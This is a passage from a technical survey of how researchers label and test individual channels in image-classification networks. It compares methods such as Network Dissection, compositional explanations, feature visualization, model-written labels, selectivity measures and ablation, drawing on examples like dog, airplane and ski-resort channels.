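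The overlap score also depends only on where a channel fires. Suppose one channel in VGG-16's last block responds to fur on a dog's head and another to the outline of the head. The activation maps there are 14 by 14, so each value covers a 16-pixel square, and a head 60 pixels across is only about four values wide. After enlargement, each channel's firing region is a smooth blob over the head. Both blobs overlap the area marked "dog" by about the same amount, so both channels could get the same label with about the same score.

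A texture label could in principle reveal the difference, but the 2017 scoring makes this unlikely. Broden's texture labels come from pictures with one label for the whole image, so the fur in an ordinary photograph of a dog has no texture label. The score for "dog" also leaves out images without object labels, so it would not change if a "dog" channel fired just as strongly on close-ups of fur from the texture collection, even though that would be good evidence that the channel detects fur. The channel might also qualify for a texture label, but Network Dissection reports only the highest-scoring concept.

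The 2020 version handles fur somewhat better, because its segmentation network can mark fur as a material in the same photographs as dogs. For most dogs, however, the dog and fur regions are nearly the same, so small errors in marking them could determine whether the channel is named "dog" or "fur".

### Combining several concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas looked for labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their method scores a formula by IoU, as Network Dissection does for single concepts. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each in every allowed way, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

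Mu and Andreas tested the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single concept per channel, not far above Network Dissection's cut-off, to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is almost inevitable, since a longer formula has more ways to fit the same firing region. But some channel names also turned out to be misleading. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, when the channel fires on sports fields in general, and a longer formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts raised the IoU to 0.17.

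Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful channels had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three objects have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A person can see this shared local shape in the pictures, but the formula lists only object names.

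More recent work has found two weaknesses in these labels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that the formulas describe only a channel's highest activations. Beam search can also miss the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search guaranteed to find it, and showed that 10–40% of the beam-search formulas were not the best when the concepts overlapped. Object, part and colour labels often overlap, as they do on the black cat's leg.

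### Looking at the images that excite a channel most

The simplest way to name a channel is to look at the photographs that activate it most strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much people learn from such photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw sets of images that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was fairly easy because the two photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. Participants could also succeed without knowing whether the channel responded to dogs or to fur.

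It is also hard to tell from top images that a label is too general. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a channel that fires only on pets. In a set of images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the dogs and the cat. These pets are also animals, so "animal" fits the top images as well as "pet" does. IoU also counts the animals on which the channel does not fire, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

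Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to test 18 ways of scoring labels with two checks. They randomly removed half of a concept's labels, or randomly added enough to double the number, and looked at whether the score fell. The score based on top images never fell when labels were added. IoU passed both checks. However, detecting these random changes is easier than telling "dog" from "dog fur".

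### Synthesizing an image for a channel

Feature visualization creates an image that excites a channel instead of searching for an existing image. Like texture synthesis, it adjusts random noise step by step, but it does so to raise the channel's activation. Extra constraints make the result look less noisy. The image may show, for example, feathers or a dog's snout, and a researcher names the channel accordingly.

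Borowski and colleagues found that synthesized images also help people, but less than photographs do. People were 82% accurate with synthesized images and 92% accurate with photographs. With only one reference image, their accuracy was 65% with a synthesized image and 73% with a photograph.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a channel's visualization can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They built a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images, and used it to create a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. Applying this method to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used another method to give all 512 channels of one layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

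Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet, since ordinary networks contain no such deliberate trick. They synthesized images for the output units, whose correct names are known, and compared the activations these images caused with those caused by photographs. For example, in the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of cats and synthesized cats produced activations about as different as photographs of cats and photographs of other classes did. The similarity between photographs and synthesized images of the same class rose only in the last third. An image can therefore strongly excite the "cat" output while exciting earlier channels quite differently from a photograph of a cat.

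Visualization shows roughly which input makes a channel's value highest, and sometimes which makes it lowest. Geirhos and colleagues show theoretically that, without strong extra knowledge about the channel, this can't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to any other image, or even of whether that response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Visualizations can still be informative in practice, as Borowski's participants showed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm those hypotheses.

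### Labels written by other models

Several newer methods use another AI model to choose or write the label. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared five methods in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), using 100 random channels from the last block of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Crowd workers looked at images from across each channel's full range of activations and marked which ones contained the labelled concept. Each label's score was the correlation between those marks and the channel's activations. A perfect label would score 1, and one unrelated to the channel would score about 0.

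The table gives two versions of each result, one from human ratings alone and one that combines the ratings with estimates from SigLIP, a network that matches images with text.

| Method | How it gets a label | Human ratings | With SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | picks the concept that best predicts all activations | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | picks a concept by using CLIP to match images with words | 0.15 | 0.18 |
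| Describe-and-Dissect | has language models describe the top images | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| INVERT | picks an ImageNet class or group of classes | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | lets a language-model agent study, generate and edit images | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Even the best result, a correlation of 0.21, means that the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a channel's activation. Some of the shortfall comes from the workers, who made mistakes on about 13% of the images in a trial. But the methods that relied on language models did no better than simpler ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods describe the top images too specifically, so their labels don't fit weaker activations.

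Network Dissection didn't qualify for the crowd study. In a preliminary comparison that used SigLIP in place of people, its labels scored 0.12, while those from Linear Explanations scored 0.24. Oikarinen and colleagues think Network Dissection's dataset, Broden, lacks the concepts needed to label late layers of an ImageNet network, such as animal species.

Showing a model better evidence may improve the labels it writes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, label ResNet-50 channels better when the prompt includes contrastive examples. In principle, an image of a furry rug that does not activate a "dog" channel would be a useful contrastive example.

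Another way to test a label is to generate images from it. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a text-to-image model makes a set of pictures for each candidate label, and the score compares the channel's average activation on each set. A label scores 1 if its pictures excite the channel more than those of any other label, and 0 if they excite it least. According to Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, tests with generated images tend to favour labels that are too specific, because the images don't cover everything that excites the channel. For example, a channel for all cats would respond well to pictures made for "black cat". Such a test also can't separate "dog" from "dog fur" if all the generated dogs are furry.

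## How well an object label predicts when a channel fires

If a channel detects dogs, the label "dog" should let you predict whether it will fire on a new picture. An IoU score is only a rough guide to this. A channel can score badly because it misses many dogs, because it fires on other things, or because it fires only on the dog's muzzle, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### What "detects" could require

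A dog detector should fire on most pictures of dogs and few other pictures. Its hit rate is the share of dog pictures it fires on, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures it fires on. Its precision is the share of dog pictures among all the pictures it fires on. A channel usually counts as firing on a picture if the highest value in its activation map exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show dogs, and a channel fires on 80 of those and on 90 of the other 900. Its hit rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate 10% and its precision 80 / 170, or 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures showed dogs, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give 8 hits and 99 false alarms, and precision would drop to about 7%. Precision therefore depends on how common dogs are in the test pictures. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity "recall", because they treat the label as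 a prediction of the channel's activity.)

According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a common practical criterion is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can be used to classify that concept. A channel's hit rate and false-alarm rate measure how well it meets this criterion. But a dog detector in the fuller sense should also fire because of the features that make something a dog, and ordinary photographs rarely test this.

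Some studies instead compare a unit's average responses to different categories. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, a unit counts as face-selective if it responds more strongly to faces than to scenes, bodies, objects, written characters and scrambled images, each tested separately. Such a unit can still miss many faces and fire on many other things, because averages are a poor guide to how it responds to individual pictures. Units may even meet this kind of standard without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in networks with random weights. Units selective for gazanias, a kind of flower, responded more to intact pictures of the flower than to scrambled or texture-like versions.

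### Four readings of a "dog" channel

A channel labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal, to a part such as an ear or muzzle, to fur, or to the places where people photograph dogs. The table shows how an idealised channel of each kind would behave. The photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and the last picture has a plain background.

| Picture | Whole dog | Part or local shape | Fur texture | Usual surroundings |
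|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Black silhouette on white | fires | fires if the part shows in the outline | does not fire | does not fire |
| Sheet of fur | does not fire | does not fire | fires | does not fire |
| The photograph cut into patches and shuffled | does not fire | fires if a patch contains the part | fires | fires |
| Dog shape filled with elephant skin | fires | fires if the part's contours survive | does not fire | does not fire |

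Real channels are less clear-cut. A channel that needs both a dog's layout and its fur would not fire on the silhouette or the elephant-skin dog, although it would arguably be the best dog detector. A channel might also fail to fire on a silhouette because silhouettes look so unlike photographs. The sheet of fur is a more informative test, because a channel that needs a whole dog would be unlikely to respond strongly to it.

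The surroundings are easier to test separately. *LINE* (2026) used an image-editing model to erase the labelled object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. The activations of two ResNet-50 channels, one labelled volcano and the other steam train, fell to nearly zero when the object was erased. The scenery alone was therefore not enough to activate them in these pictures. But erasing a train removes both its shape and its metal surface, so this test can't separate their effects.

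Philosophers have discussed a more general version of this problem. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, suggests that where people see a plane, a CNN may see "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Räz connects this to Quine's argument about the indeterminacy of reference. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means a rabbit or an attached set of rabbit parts. Seeing more rabbits doesn't help the linguist, because every rabbit comes with its parts. Räz thinks that synthetic pictures and a systematic combination of methods could reduce the problem to some extent, which is a good reason to use pictures like those in the lower rows of the table.

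### Gale and colleagues' search for object detectors

Gale and colleagues (2020) checked how reliably a large set of units in AlexNet fire on objects, in *Are there any "object detectors" in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* The units included channels in the last convolutional layer and units in the fully connected layers after it. A fully connected unit combines all the values in the previous layer, so it has one value per picture instead of a map.

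Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity, the degree to which a unit prefers one class. The strictest, localist selectivity, requires every picture of the class to activate the unit more than any picture outside the class does. None of the hidden units they tested in AlexNet met this requirement.

Another measure is precision among the pictures that activate a unit most. It can be high even when the unit misses nearly all pictures of the labelled object. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training pictures per class. If 95 of a unit's top 100 pictures show monarch butterflies, its precision is 95%. But with a threshold that only those 100 pictures exceed, the unit detects 95 of the roughly 1,200 monarch pictures, a hit rate of about 8%.

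Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares averages instead:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all other pictures. Suppose a unit averages 10 for butterflies and 1 for everything else. Its CCMAS is 9 / 11, or 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. But the average of 1 could come from a tenth of the other pictures activating the unit at 10 and the rest not activating it at all. If one picture in a thousand shows a butterfly, then for each butterfly picture, about a hundred other pictures would activate the unit as strongly as a typical butterfly does.

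Gale and colleagues found that precision and CCMAS gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. They recommend signal-detection measures, which combine hits with false alarms. One of these, informedness, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a unit that fires at random scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Using such measures, they found that even the most selective hidden units in AlexNet missed many pictures of their preferred class, fired on many pictures of other classes, or both.

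People also tried to recognise objects in images synthesized to excite individual AlexNet units. They usually could for output units, but rarely for hidden units. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, since a synthesized image may poorly predict how a unit responds to photographs.

Gale and colleagues then tested units that others had described as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet networks trained on ImageNet or Places365. These units also had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and the researchers concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

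### An airplane channel in a network trained on scenes

Bau and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. Their main example was unit 150, a channel in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes from Places365. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", and pictures of these scenes don't always contain an airplane. Network Dissection still labelled the channel "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%.

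Bau and colleagues then used the channel to classify ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. They counted a picture as an airplane if the highest value in the channel's activation map exceeded 23.4. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other object classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes the rule accepts and the share of other pictures it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

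The low IoU and the high accuracy are compatible because IoU compares areas, while accuracy measures how well a channel predicts which pictures contain the object. The 2020 version of Network Dissection counts every channel as firing on about 1% of all positions. If airplanes covered only 0.2% of the area in a collection of scene photographs, a channel that fired on every airplane pixel would have an IoU of at most 0.2 / 1, or about 20%. A channel that fires only on tail fins also has a low IoU because it covers little of the plane, but it can predict very well which pictures contain an airplane.

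The accuracy is also compatible with Gale and colleagues' results, because balanced accuracy gives airplanes as much weight as all other objects combined. A score of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, and many pairs of hit and false-alarm rates give that score. The table shows what three of these pairs would mean for 10,000 pictures spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Twenty of the pictures would show airplanes.

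| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Airplanes found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.2% | 1% | 14 | 100 | 13% |
| 85.6% | 14.4% | 17 | 1,437 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 23.8% | 19 | 2,375 | 0.8% |

In all three cases, most of the pictures that make the channel fire don't show an airplane, even though the channel is far better than chance at separating airplanes from other things. For precision to reach 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.15%.

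Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in their check for missing labels. When they removed half of a concept's labels, this form of balanced accuracy (their "inverse balanced accuracy") fell noticeably for only 64% of the units, compared with 94% for IoU. Balanced accuracy can therefore favour a label that is too narrow. For example, a channel might fire on every dog and nothing else, in a collection where 10% of the pictures show dogs and 0.1% show beagles. The label "beagle" would then have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, for a balanced accuracy of about 95%. A channel for shiny tubes could similarly score well with the label "airplane".

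Unit 150 is also limited as evidence about ImageNet networks because its network was trained on scenes. An airplane is useful evidence for an airfield or a hangar, so an intermediate airplane channel would help a scene network recognize those places. An ImageNet network has airplane classes among its outputs, and its hidden channels may be more useful if they detect wings, windows or metal. But training on scenes can't explain the whole disagreement, because Gale and colleagues also found poor detectors in networks trained on Places365.

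### How often labelled units fire on other things

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured false alarms directly in a ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, trained to classify scenes. A reasoning program labelled the 64 units of the network's last hidden layer by searching about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The researchers then collected Google images for each label and recorded how often a unit's activation was above zero.

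Unit 22, labelled "skyscraper", responded to 99% of the skyscraper pictures and 55% of the others. Only 22% of the other pictures activated it above a fifth of its maximum, so a higher threshold rules out many false positives. Dalal and colleagues also tried requiring several "skyscraper" units to respond at once.

| Units that must respond together | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures | Difference |
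|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 44.5 points |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 60.5 points |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 66.3 points |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 67.5 points |

The first two additions remove nearly half the false alarms and lower the hit rate by only four points. Adding the fourth unit removes many more false alarms but also excludes almost as many skyscrapers. Dalal and colleagues expected individual units to respond to several things, and the combination of units that respond together to carry more specific information.

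They also checked whether the false-alarm rates held for photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes. Many rates were lower there, but with the threshold at a fifth of the maximum, the rate for "buffet" rose from 12% to 26%. Buffets probably share more features with the rooms in ADE20K than with random web images. A channel's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which other pictures are used to measure it.

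*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) found a similar pattern in an InceptionV3, a descendant of GoogLeNet, retrained on ten types of scene. A unit's label was accepted if the unit responded to at least 80% of the web images for it, which 32 of 64 units did. But those 32 units also responded to between 23% and 78% of the images for other labels. The "dishwasher" unit was the most selective, responding to 96% of dishwasher images and 25% of the others. The "fence" unit responded to 99% of fence images and 78% of the others. Its activations were still significantly higher for fences, so statistical significance is not enough to make a unit a useful fence detector.

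### Freiesleben's objection to naming single units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that networks may well learn human concepts but probably don't store them in single units. In Freiesleben's view, part of a network represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

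Freiesleben thinks the evidence from Network Dissection is weak. The best examples in the 2017 paper reach an overlap (IoU) of about 30%, and a channel needs only 4% to get a label. Even in the ResNet, which Bau and colleagues had judged the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of the channels passed this cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any channel. Up to 37 channels shared the label "airplane". A high overlap also doesn't show that the network uses the channel. Freiesleben cites a 2018 experiment in which removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average, and infers that even deleting all 37 airplane channels would probably do little harm.

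Freiesleben also points to experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed the training procedure to make units respond less selectively to particular classes. This sometimes improved accuracy, so networks can classify well without selective units, although a network that has them may still use them.

The overlap figures are the weakest part of the case. Freiesleben reads an IoU of 30% as a match of only 30%, but if the two regions are equally large, it means 46% of each lies inside the other. The fixed firing area also limits the score, as the airplane example showed. Criticism of the low cut-off is fairer, since that cut-off admits channels that fire mostly on other things.

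The 37 airplane channels are more ambiguous. They might be near copies of one another, or they might respond to tails, engines, wings and white fuselages, in which case many would be part detectors labelled "airplane". Either way, several channels together could identify airplanes far better than any one of them, as Dalal and colleagues found with skyscraper units. This would support the idea that the network has information about airplanes, but it would also largely support Freiesleben's point about single units.

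The best reply is about the channels' role and comes from ablation experiments that Freiesleben doesn't discuss. For each of 365 scene classes, Bau and colleagues set the 20 most important of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero. The network's accuracy at telling that class from all others fell to 53% on average, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A small group of channels can therefore be essential for recognizing a class. But Bau and colleagues chose the channels for their effect on recognizing a scene, not for their labels, so the result doesn't show that the "airplane" channels detect airplanes.

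A group of units can also help recognize things its label doesn't cover. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, researchers disabled units that responded selectively to faces and measured how much this impaired recognition of each ImageNet class. ImageNet has no "face" class, but recognition fell most for several dog breeds and for classes whose pictures often include people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle".

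## Altering images, deleting channels and reading weights to test a label

A "dog" channel that responds to every photograph of a dog could be detecting the animal's shape or its fur. To find out which, researchers can alter the image and record the channel's response, or delete the channel and record how the network's answers change. They can also read the learned weights to work out which arrangement of patterns from earlier layers would activate the channel.

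### Restyling the photographs

Suppose the peak activation of a channel labelled "airplane" averages 40 on photographs of airplanes and 10 on other photographs. A researcher re-renders the airplane photographs in the styles of random paintings, which keeps the outlines but replaces the textures of metal and paint. If the average stays near 40, the channel doesn't depend on an airplane's usual surface. If it falls to 10, the channel depends on something that the restyling removed.

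A channel may respond less after style transfer for reasons other than the loss of texture. Style transfer also disturbs small contours, such as the rims of windows, and the results look so unlike photographs that every channel might respond less. Comparing the drop with that of other channels in the same layer would help to rule out a general effect. A channel that keeps firing is easier to interpret, but it could be responding to the whole airplane or only to a tail fin. You would also need shuffled pictures to tell which, as the table of four readings showed for a "dog" channel.

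In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues compare the units' sensitivity to texture and to shape, using a stylization method based on Geirhos and colleagues' work. They mention this analysis in the main text but don't give its results there.

### Deleting one channel at a time

Chen and colleagues set each channel to zero in turn and checked which of the network's answers to cue-conflict images changed. A channel's shape score is the number of images that the network assigned to their shape category before the channel was set to zero and to another category afterwards. Its texture score is the same count for images that the network first assigned to their texture category. Chen and colleagues also labelled the 1,152 channels in AlexNet's five convolutional layers with Network Dissection, so they could compare each channel's label with its effect.

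For AlexNet channels with a texture label, the average texture score was almost twice the average shape score, which seems to confirm the labels. But the average shape score was also above zero, so these channels help the network recognise shapes too.

This second result is stronger than it looks, because AlexNet gives 2.8 texture answers for every shape answer even with no channels deleted, based on the shape bias of 26.4% that Chen and colleagues measured. If deleting a channel changed both kinds of answer at the same rate, its texture score would be 2.8 times its shape score. For texture-labelled channels the ratio was almost 2, so deleting them changed a larger share of the shape answers than of the texture answers, possibly because a texture-biased network gives most of its shape answers by a narrow margin and any damage overturns them more easily. A ratio below 2.8 therefore doesn't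 prove that a channel specialises in shape.

Two of AlexNet's texture-labelled channels show how much the ratio can vary.

| Channel | Network Dissection label | Shape score | Texture score | Texture score divided by shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, channel 19 | spiralled | 18 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Layer 5, channel 221 | cobwebbed | 3 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Equal effect on both kinds of answer | – | – | – | 2.8 |

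The "spiralled" channel has an IoU of 0.057, a little above the cut-off for a label. The photographs that activate it most contain circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. When Chen and colleagues deleted the channel, AlexNet stopped recognising some clocks and cars by their shape. It also stopped recognising some cars, birds, chairs and bicycles by their texture, many of them reddish pink. One image whose classification changed has the shape of a clock and the texture of a bicycle, both of which involve circles.

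The simplest explanation is that the channel responds to round outlines. By the receptive-field formula, a value in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer can depend on a patch 131 pixels wide, which is enough for a wheel or a small clock face. The same response would help the network recognise both a clock's shape and a "bicycle texture" full of wheels. In that case the channel detects a local shape, and it has a texture label only because Broden has "spiralled" but no "circle". But round outlines don't explain the pink birds and chairs, so the channel may also respond to colour.

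The "cobwebbed" channel is a much better candidate for a texture detector. According to Chen and colleagues, it helps AlexNet recognise animals by their fur. Deleting it disturbed texture answers at about twice the rate of shape answers. Deleting the "spiralled" channel, which Network Dissection puts in the same category, had the opposite effect, disturbing shape answers at about twice the rate of texture answers.

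Chen and colleagues conclude that a single label doesn't fully describe what a channel does, and they recommend adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes to Network Dissection's vocabulary.

Deleting channels one at a time can underestimate the importance of channels that are near copies of each other. If five channels all respond to fur, the network may do almost as well with any four of them, and all five will then have low scores. The scores also combine all 16 categories. For a channel labelled "dog", it would be more informative to count only the network's "dog" answers and check whether deleting the channel removes them mainly for dog-shaped images or for images with dog fur.

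### The ski-resort channels

Ablation works best for showing that a network depends on a few channels. Bau and colleagues ablated channels in a VGG-16 trained on scenes, looking most closely at how it recognized ski resorts. They deleted the last layer's 512 channels one at a time, ranked them by how much each deletion hurt ski-resort recognition on training pictures, and tested the ranking on pictures held back from training. The four most important channels are labelled as detecting snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then deleted groups of channels.

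| Channels set to zero | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Deleting 4 of the 512 channels removed more than half of the network's advantage over guessing when recognising ski resorts. After the top 20 were deleted, the network could hardly recognise a ski resort but classified scenes in general almost as well as before. When only those 20 channels were kept, it could still recognise ski resorts but very little else.

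Ablation can't confirm that the labels are accurate, though they are plausible, since a person would also look for snow and mountains. Suppose the "snow" channel responds to any large, smooth, white area. Ski resorts have many of these, so later layers would still learn to treat the channel as evidence for a ski resort, and deleting it would do just as much damage. Ablation measures how later layers use a channel's output, but what makes the channel fire depends on earlier layers, which ablation doesn't change.

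Deleting the channel that responds to people in hats makes VGG-16 worse at recognising baseball fields and construction sites, which suggests that the network can no longer detect caps and helmets. Bau calls such evidence circumstantial because we can't directly check what a classifier detects without the channel.

To see the effect of deleting channels, Bau and colleagues used a network that generates pictures of churches. They deleted the 20 channels that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. These channels therefore help to draw trees. However, the result doesn't show whether a "tree" channel in a classifier responds to a tree's outline or its leaves, because a generator's channels help to produce pictures rather than respond to them.

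An adversarial attack on VGG-16 provides more direct evidence about what its channels respond to. Bau and colleagues changed the pixels of a ski-resort picture too slightly for a person to notice, but the network then classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree channels fired less, and channels labelled "bed", "sofa" and "head" fired where the picture showed none of these things. A "bed" channel can therefore fire when a person would see neither the shape nor the texture of a bed. The attack was designed to mislead the network, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

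Units that respond strongly to a class tend to matter more for recognising it. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, disabling face-selective units most impaired recognition of the classes whose pictures activated those units most strongly, with a correlation of −0.61. Disabling such units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces more than its response to other categories, so face-selective units in different layers are linked. But units that respond to skin or eyes could produce both results.

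### Varied images for one unit

To find out what a channel responds to, it helps to know which changes to an image make no difference to it. Ordinary feature visualization tends to produce a single image, which can't show this. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, instead searched for a set of images that all excite the same unit but differ from one another as much as possible. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to maximise

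$$L = \sum_{i} y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y(x_i)$ is the unit's activation on image $x_i$, and $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that image according to a model of natural images. The distance $d$ between two images is the difference between the activations they cause in the preceding layer. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much it matters that the images look natural, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters that they differ from each other.

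The last term rewards the distance between the two most similar images. If it rewarded the average distance, the search could produce three copies of one image and three copies of its opposite, which would be far apart on average but include only two distinct images. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

They applied the method to VGG-19's early layers, through the third block. In the first layer of that block, the smallest distance between images could grow at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while the activation stayed above 90%. A network with the same architecture but random weights allowed much less variation, so VGG-19 must have learned to ignore these differences.

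Different units were insensitive to different changes in the image. One responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the lines, as long as their spacing and colour were right. Cadena and colleagues call this unit a texture detector. Another, which they call a shape detector, responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field. The circle could vary in size and colour but not in position.

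Cadena and colleagues placed units between these extremes with two measures:

- **Shift invariance.** They synthesized an image twice as wide as the receptive field, adjusting it so that every crop would excite the unit as much as possible. The measure is the average activation on these crops divided by the average activation on the varied images. It is high for the grid unit, because any part of a large grid is still a grid. It is low for the circle unit, because most crops have the circle in the wrong place.
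- **Tolerance to local deformation.** They blended the six varied images in pairs, which gives 15 blends, and divided the average activation on the blends by the average on the originals. Blending two grids that run in different directions spoils both, but blending two circles of slightly different sizes still gives something like a circle.

In VGG-19, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, and shift invariance tended to decrease in later layers. ResNet-50's early layers, unlike VGG-19's, had almost no units that behaved like the grid detector. ResNet-50 still tends to classify cue-conflict images by texture, as VGG networks do, so texture bias doesn't require early channels that ignore position. Even if ResNet-50's early channels are sensitive to arrangement, the final averaging step can discard that information.

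The first measure also reveals a problem with some feature visualizations. A common method adjusts an image to raise the channel's values across the whole activation map rather than at one position. Because the filter is the same everywhere, this tends to fill the image with repeated patterns, whatever the channel detects. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit that responds to a circular pattern in its top right corner, with rays pointing to the bottom left. The whole-map method produced a field of slanted edges without the circle. A texture-like image from this method is therefore weak evidence that the channel detects a texture.

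All the units in this study have small receptive fields, 24 to 48 pixels wide in VGG-19's third block, so a "shape detector" here detects a local shape. The method would be very useful for a "dog" channel in the last block, where it could show whether the varied images share a kind of fur or the shape of a head. But late channels respond to larger and more complicated patterns, which are harder to synthesize as natural-looking images.

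### Finding an arrangement in the weights

Each weight in a filter applies to one earlier channel at one position. If a channel's weights for the same earlier channel differ between positions, it can respond to how patterns are arranged. A simplified "car" channel, for example, could have two inputs, a window channel and a wheel channel, and only two positions.

| Position | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
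|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

The "car" channel gives a weight of +1 to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and −1 to windows at the bottom and wheels at the top. An upright car activates the window channel at the top with a value of 2 and the wheel channel at the bottom with a value of 3, so the "car" channel's value is 2×1 + 3×1 = 5. An upside-down car has its wheels at the top and its windows at the bottom, so the value is 3×(−1) + 2×(−1) = −5, which the network sets to zero. If all four weights were +1, both cars would give 5, and the channel would respond to windows and wheels in any arrangement. Researchers call a group of connected channels like this a circuit.

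The conclusion depends on the earlier channels being named accurately. If the "wheel" channel responds to any circle, as AlexNet's "spiralled" channel seems to, then the "car" channel needs circles at the bottom, not wheels. A single layer also covers only a small part of the arrangement. In the last block of VGG-16, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so a 3-by-3 filter can compare patterns whose centres are at most 32 pixels apart in each direction. Relating a dog's head to its tail would take several layers, and each channel in that block has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights to read.

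Curve detectors, a simpler case, are channels in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) that respond to curves of a particular orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as probably the network's best-characterised neurons, largely because of earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues. Most of them are in the 5-by-5 filter branch of one early layer.

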